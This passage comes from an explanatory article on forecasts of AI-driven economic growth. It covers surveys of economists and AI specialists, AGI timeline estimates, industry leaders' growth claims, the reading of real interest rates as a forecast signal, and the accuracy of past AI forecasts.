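| Growth per year, 2045–2049 | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth if progress is rapid, 2025–2029 | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth if progress is rapid, 2045–2049 | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| 80% interval for the row above | 1.0–7.0% | 2.3–9.3% | 1.0–7.0% | 2.5–7.1% |

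Economists gave rapid progress a 14 per cent chance. If it happens, the median economist expects growth of 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, with an 80 per cent chance of growth between 1 and 7 per cent. Karger and his co-authors pooled the economists' forecasts for this scenario and found a 10 per cent chance of growth above 8.4 per cent. Economists as a group therefore put the chance of rapid progress followed by growth that fast at only about 1.4 per cent (0.14 × 0.10).

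The forecasts for 2025–2029 are weak evidence of what people expect from advanced AI, because most of that period comes before AI reaches the level described. For instance, if growth is 2.3 per cent in each of the first two years, it must average about 4 per cent in the last three for the five-year average to reach 3.3 per cent. Forecasts for the late 2040s are better evidence of what people think very capable AI would do. The median economist expects total factor productivity (TFP) to be growing by 2.5 per cent a year by then if AI progress is rapid. That is just short of triple the 2025 rate of 0.97 per cent, and a tripling is the lowest threshold that Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose.

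### Why do they expect so little?

Economists in the survey forecast growth of 2.5 per cent, about the current rate, whereas most official forecasters expect growth to slow as the population ages. The two other long-range forecasts in the paper put growth in the late 2040s at 1.3 and 1.6 per cent. The surveyed economists therefore expect AI, perhaps with other factors, to add about a percentage point a year to those forecasts.

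Their most common reason for not expecting more was slow and uneven diffusion, and they cited how long electricity, cars and personal computers took to spread. Many also mentioned trade wars, an ageing population, falling immigration and shortages of energy and chips. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, some doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth because none has done so.

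Fewer workers would also limit growth. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62 to 55 per cent by 2050. Comparing this with the forecast for slow progress, Karger and his co-authors calculate that AI would account for roughly 10 million lost jobs. The median economist expects output per hour to grow by 4 per cent a year in the late 2040s, half a percentage point faster than GDP.

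The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 tended to expect breakthroughs in science and technology large enough to outweigh all this. Some thought American GDP might stop being a useful measure, because much of the economy could be in outer space or the United States might no longer exist.

The survey has weaknesses. Only about 3 per cent of the invited experts finished it, and just two of the 69 economists came from its list of famous ones. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, though adjusting for experience and region changed the results little. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have drawn forecasts towards them.

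### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

Economists and AI specialists gave slow AI progress almost the same probability. If AI becomes very capable, the specialists expect growth in the late 2040s to be 1.8 percentage points higher than the economists do. But forecasts differ more within each group than between the two groups.

Karger and his co-authors divided the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029 by source. About 84 per cent comes from each economist's own uncertainty, 16 per cent from disagreement over how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI, and only 0.3 per cent from disagreement over which level AI will reach.

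This contradicts Tom Cunningham, who in 2025 collected growth forecasts for the following decade. He concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", as quoted by the Forecasting Research Institute. In his view, people who expect modest growth do so because they expect less capable AI.

The 0.3 per cent is so small partly because economists think even very capable AI would change growth only slightly. According to Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*, their median growth forecasts for the late 2040s are 2 per cent with slow AI progress and 2.8 per cent with moderate progress. If one economist gives rapid progress a 5 per cent chance, another gives it 25 per cent, and both think it would raise growth from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent, their overall forecasts differ by 0.2 percentage points. If both thought it would raise growth to 30 per cent, their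 forecasts would differ by 5.5 points. Cunningham could therefore be right about people who expect enormous effects, even though the survey contradicts him about economists.

The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so it covers both AI that is slightly better than people at most tasks and AI that is vastly better at all of them. Two respondents who both assume rapid progress may be imagining AI of different abilities, which would look like a disagreement about economics in the survey results. Karger and his co-authors think the problem is small, because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

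A survey of Anthropic's staff gives Cunningham some support. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared them with American adults:

| | Anthropic staff | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 91% | 39% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their present work by 2030 | Over 50% | 5% of workers |
| Say AI cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less | 59% | 26% of those who use AI at work |

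In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So staff and other workers seem to agree on how AI that can do people's jobs would affect unemployment, but disagree on whether AI will soon be able to do them. They could easily agree that automation eliminates jobs and still disagree about how fast it makes the economy grow. The staff also report much larger time savings, so the two groups differ over AI's effects as well as its abilities.

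### When do people expect AGI?

Forecasts of AGI give much earlier dates than forecasts of very fast economic growth, and they vary widely because their definitions differ. Metaculus has two well-known questions on AGI. The first is about "weakly general" AI, a single system that can pass a fairly easy Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person), a language test and a school mathematics exam, and master an old video game. The second is about a general system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and do well on exam questions and programming problems.

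The Forecasting Research Institute has a standing panel of several hundred experts. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe its methods in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) requires AGI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, and requires most of the panel to agree that it exists.

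The next table adds two forecasts from outside these projects: a survey of 2,778 AI researchers and Ajeya Cotra's update of her 2020 report, which moved her median date from 2050 to 2040.

| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026: "weakly general" AI | Pass two language tests and an exam, and master a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026: general AI | Pass harder tests and assemble a model car | October 2032 |
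| Cotra, 2022 | Speed up world growth tenfold if used wherever profitable | 2040 |
| AI researchers, published 2024 | Outperform people at all tasks | 2047 |
| Institute's panel, 2026: superforecasters | Beat 90% of professionals in all non-physical occupations | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Institute's panel, 2026: experts | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The dates from the panel look earlier than they are, because they assume that AGI arrives this century. The median expert put the chance of that at 80 per cent. Half of 80 is 40, so the experts give AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the date by which they think it more likely than not must be later. (This is approximate, since it combines two medians.)

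The Metaculus date of 2032 and the panel's date of 2050 could both be right, because they use different definitions. A system might hold a two-hour conversation and build a model car in 2032 but remain worse than a good tax lawyer or air traffic controller until 2050. However, the panel's definition leaves out physical work, which building the model car requires. A system that met the panel's definition could therefore leave most of the bottlenecks in construction and care in place.

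None of the definitions based on ability includes growth. Metaculus' median date for a 30 per cent rise in world output is 2055, 23 years after its date for general AI. This gap does not measure the expected delay between AGI and explosive growth, because different people answered the two questions, probably at different times, and some of those who expect AGI early may not have answered the question about growth.

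### What do people in the AI industry expect?

Some of the best-known people in the AI industry expect much faster growth than anything in the survey. Moll and Imas quote Dario Amodei, who says AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that growth could reach 30 per cent a year or more in the coming decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the remark.

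Moll and Imas take Douglas to mean growth of 100 per cent a year, but he may have meant that each doubling would take longer. Two doublings over the decade would need growth of 15 per cent a year, and three would need 23 per cent.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argues that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions like a singularity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Starting from about $30 trillion, the economy would have to grow by about 10 per cent a year for four years. If his figure is in future prices, inflation would account for part of the increase, and real growth would be lower.

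Most of these statements are about what AI "could" do, so slow growth wouldn't prove them wrong. Amodei's range, as Moll and Imas quote it, has no probability attached. The people who staked money on fast growth in the August 2026 bet took a clearer position.

Insiders know more than most economists about their companies' unreleased systems. They also have reason to exaggerate, since investors pay more for shares in a company that might transform the economy. Even honest insiders may be unrepresentative, because people who expect AI to change everything are more likely to join an AI company. The AI specialists in the survey by Karger and his co-authors were much more cautious than the industry's leaders, though only 27 of them worked in the industry. In the rapid scenario, however, their pooled forecasts put the chance of growth of 10 per cent or more at about one in ten.

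Economists outside the survey mostly predict moderate gains. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon expects growth of 3 to 4 per cent a year through 2031 if there is no recession. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, described in 聯合新聞網's *金融時報調查：未來10年AI帶動全球經濟 不致造成大規模失業*, 54 per cent said AI would significantly raise growth and productivity in many or nearly all G20 countries within ten years. "Significantly" could mean half a percentage point or five, so the result is hard to compare with any threshold.

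In October 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a broader question about 2030. According to EconoTimes, roughly four in five respondents in every group thought that when 2030 ended, things would still be much like they were in 2026. This is consistent with the earlier survey, in which a majority expected moderate or rapid progress, if people think AI's abilities will advance much faster than its effects are felt. But "much like" has no agreed meaning. People could disagree about whether a world with driverless taxis everywhere and growth of 4 per cent fits that description.

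### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors who expected explosive growth could make a lot of money by acting on that expectation, so market prices might reveal what they think. Peter Klenow replied, "The stock market seems to think so," when the Kent Clark Center asked leading economists whether AI would substantially raise income growth in the United States and Western Europe within ten years.

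Share prices are hard to interpret because faster growth would raise companies' future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount those profits. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) therefore prefer to look at real interest rates, which are interest rates minus expected inflation.

Suppose a nurse earns $60,000 a year and expects to earn $600,000 in ten years' time. An extra $1,000 would help her much more now than it will then, so she saves less or borrows against her future income. If most people do the same, there are fewer lenders and more borrowers, and real interest rates rise. In the simplest model:

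real interest rate = impatience + (growth of consumption per person ÷ σ)

Impatience is the extra return people want just for waiting. σ (sigma) is another elasticity of substitution, between spending now and spending later. A low value means people strongly prefer a steady standard of living. With impatience at 1 per cent and σ at 1, growth of 1 per cent a year gives a real rate of 2 per cent, which Chow and colleagues say is close to the level in rich countries in 2023. Growth of 30 per cent would give a real rate of 31 per cent.

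Fear of extinction would also raise real interest rates, because nobody benefits from saving for a future they won't live to see. An annual extinction risk of 5 per cent would add about 5 percentage points. High real rates could therefore mean that investors expect great wealth, catastrophe or some chance of each.

The 31 per cent figure assumes that investors are certain of a boom that has already begun. Real investors would give it some probability and expect a delay. Suppose they think that consumption will grow either by 1 per cent a year for ten years, or by 1 per cent for five years and then by 30 per cent for five. It ends up 1.1 times as high without the boom and 3.9 times as high with it. With σ at 1, the model gives the price of a bond that pays $1 after inflation in ten years:

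price = (1 ÷ 1.01^10) × ((1 − chance of boom) ÷ 1.1 + chance of boom ÷ 3.9)

The next table converts the price into an annual yield.

| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 6.6% |
| 100% | 15.7% |

A 10 per cent chance of explosive growth within five years raises the yield by less than a percentage point. Heavy government borrowing or a change in central bank policy could easily raise it by as much. Real yields of around 2 per cent are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth within the decade, but weak evidence that they have ruled it out.

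Bonds of different lengths can also show when investors expect a change. If the real yield were 2 per cent on ten-year bonds and 5 per cent on twenty-year bonds, the implied real yield for the second decade would be about 8 per cent a year. This could mean investors expect the boom to come after the first ten years.

### How reliable is the signal from interest rates?

Chow and colleagues tested the link with bonds whose payments rise with inflation, which show real rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They also used forecasts by professional economists in 89 countries, and found that real rates were higher when those forecasters expected faster growth. But the bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the 10- to 20-year periods overlap heavily and provide few independent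 cases. The growth rates were also all ordinary, so the data can't show how investors would behave if they expected growth of 30 per cent.

The size of the effect depends on σ, which economists usually put between 0.2 and 2. With growth of 30 per cent, the formula gives a real interest rate of 16 per cent if σ is 2 and 151 per cent if σ is 0.2. Either rate would be obvious, but the difference matters when the probability of a boom is small.

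Uncertainty also lowers real rates, because people save more when they fear a bad outcome. In a version of the model with σ at 1, it lowers them by half the variance of growth. If investors raised their growth forecast from 1 to 3 per cent but became so unsure that the standard deviation of growth was 20 percentage points, the extra uncertainty would subtract 2 points from the real rate (0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02). This would offset the effect of higher expected growth and leave the rate at 2 per cent. A clerk who fears losing her job to AI might also save more, even if she expects the country as a whole to become rich.

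People might not feel less need for money as they get richer. If they care only about having more than their neighbours, a boom that enriches everyone gives them no reason to save less. AI might also lead to new products so attractive that a dollar is worth as much to a rich person in 2040 as to a poorer one today. For example, someone who expects to be able to buy twenty more years of healthy life in 2040 has good reason to keep saving now. In both cases, good news about AI would leave real interest rates unchanged, though fear of extinction would still raise them.

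*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, takes a more direct approach by examining American bond yields around major releases of AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average, including on inflation-linked bonds, and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if each release had persuaded investors that explosive growth was closer. In a simple model like the one above, the fall means that investors came to expect slower growth, or thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or enormous abundance, had become less likely.

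Markets respond only to surprises, so the fall doesn't show that investors considered the models unimportant. They may have expected even better ones. There were also few major releases, and news about inflation or central banks arrived in the same weeks. These results give little support to the idea that investors were becoming convinced of explosive growth in those years, but they can't show what investors believe after the advances of 2026.

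### Who has been right so far?

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's abilities. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts from the past two years with what happened. The table gives some of his examples.

| Subject of the forecast | What forecasters expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task that AI completes four times out of five, in METR's tests | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
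| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054, the median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 | Apparently September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to confirm it |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion by the end of 2026, according to superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
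| Large effects on GDP and employment | Not by now, according to most forecasters | None visible |

Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he was still too cautious. He gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. He judged that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the company heads predicted within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

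The Forecasting Research Institute found errors in the same direction when it scored forecasts on 38 short-range questions, all answerable by mid-2025, from a tournament on long-term risks. It found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate, and that both groups beat educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

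These errors are a good reason to bring forward AGI dates that depend on test results, but a much weaker reason to bring forward dates for fast growth. Someone who expects 2 per cent growth forever and someone who expects explosive growth in 2032 would both have correctly predicted an ordinary economy in 2026. We can't judge which of them understands the economy better from the insiders' record of forecasting AI abilities.

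Better news about AI also doesn't seem to change growth forecasts much. When members of the Institute's expert panel answered similar questions in February 2026, they gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than respondents in the main survey had, but their economic forecasts were almost the same. The small difference makes sense because doubling the 14 per cent chance that economists give rapid progress would raise their average growth forecast for the late 2040s by only about 0.15 percentage points. Their forecast would move much further only if they changed their minds about what capable AI does to an economy.

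Nobody has a good record on that question, because no economy has had such AI. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that could be settled within months or a few years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* finds that accuracy fell faster over time on subjects where experts had no advantage even in the short run. Economists have an advantage because they know how slowly earlier technologies spread, but they would lose it if AI spread differently.

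The survey's forecasts for 2025–2029 can be checked in 2030, but the results may not show whether economists or AI specialists were more accurate. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects growth of 3.3 per cent a year and the median AI specialist expects 3.7 per cent, a gap that one good or bad year could close. Their forecasts for the late 2040s differ enough to show which group was right, but by then it will be too late for the forecasts to be useful.
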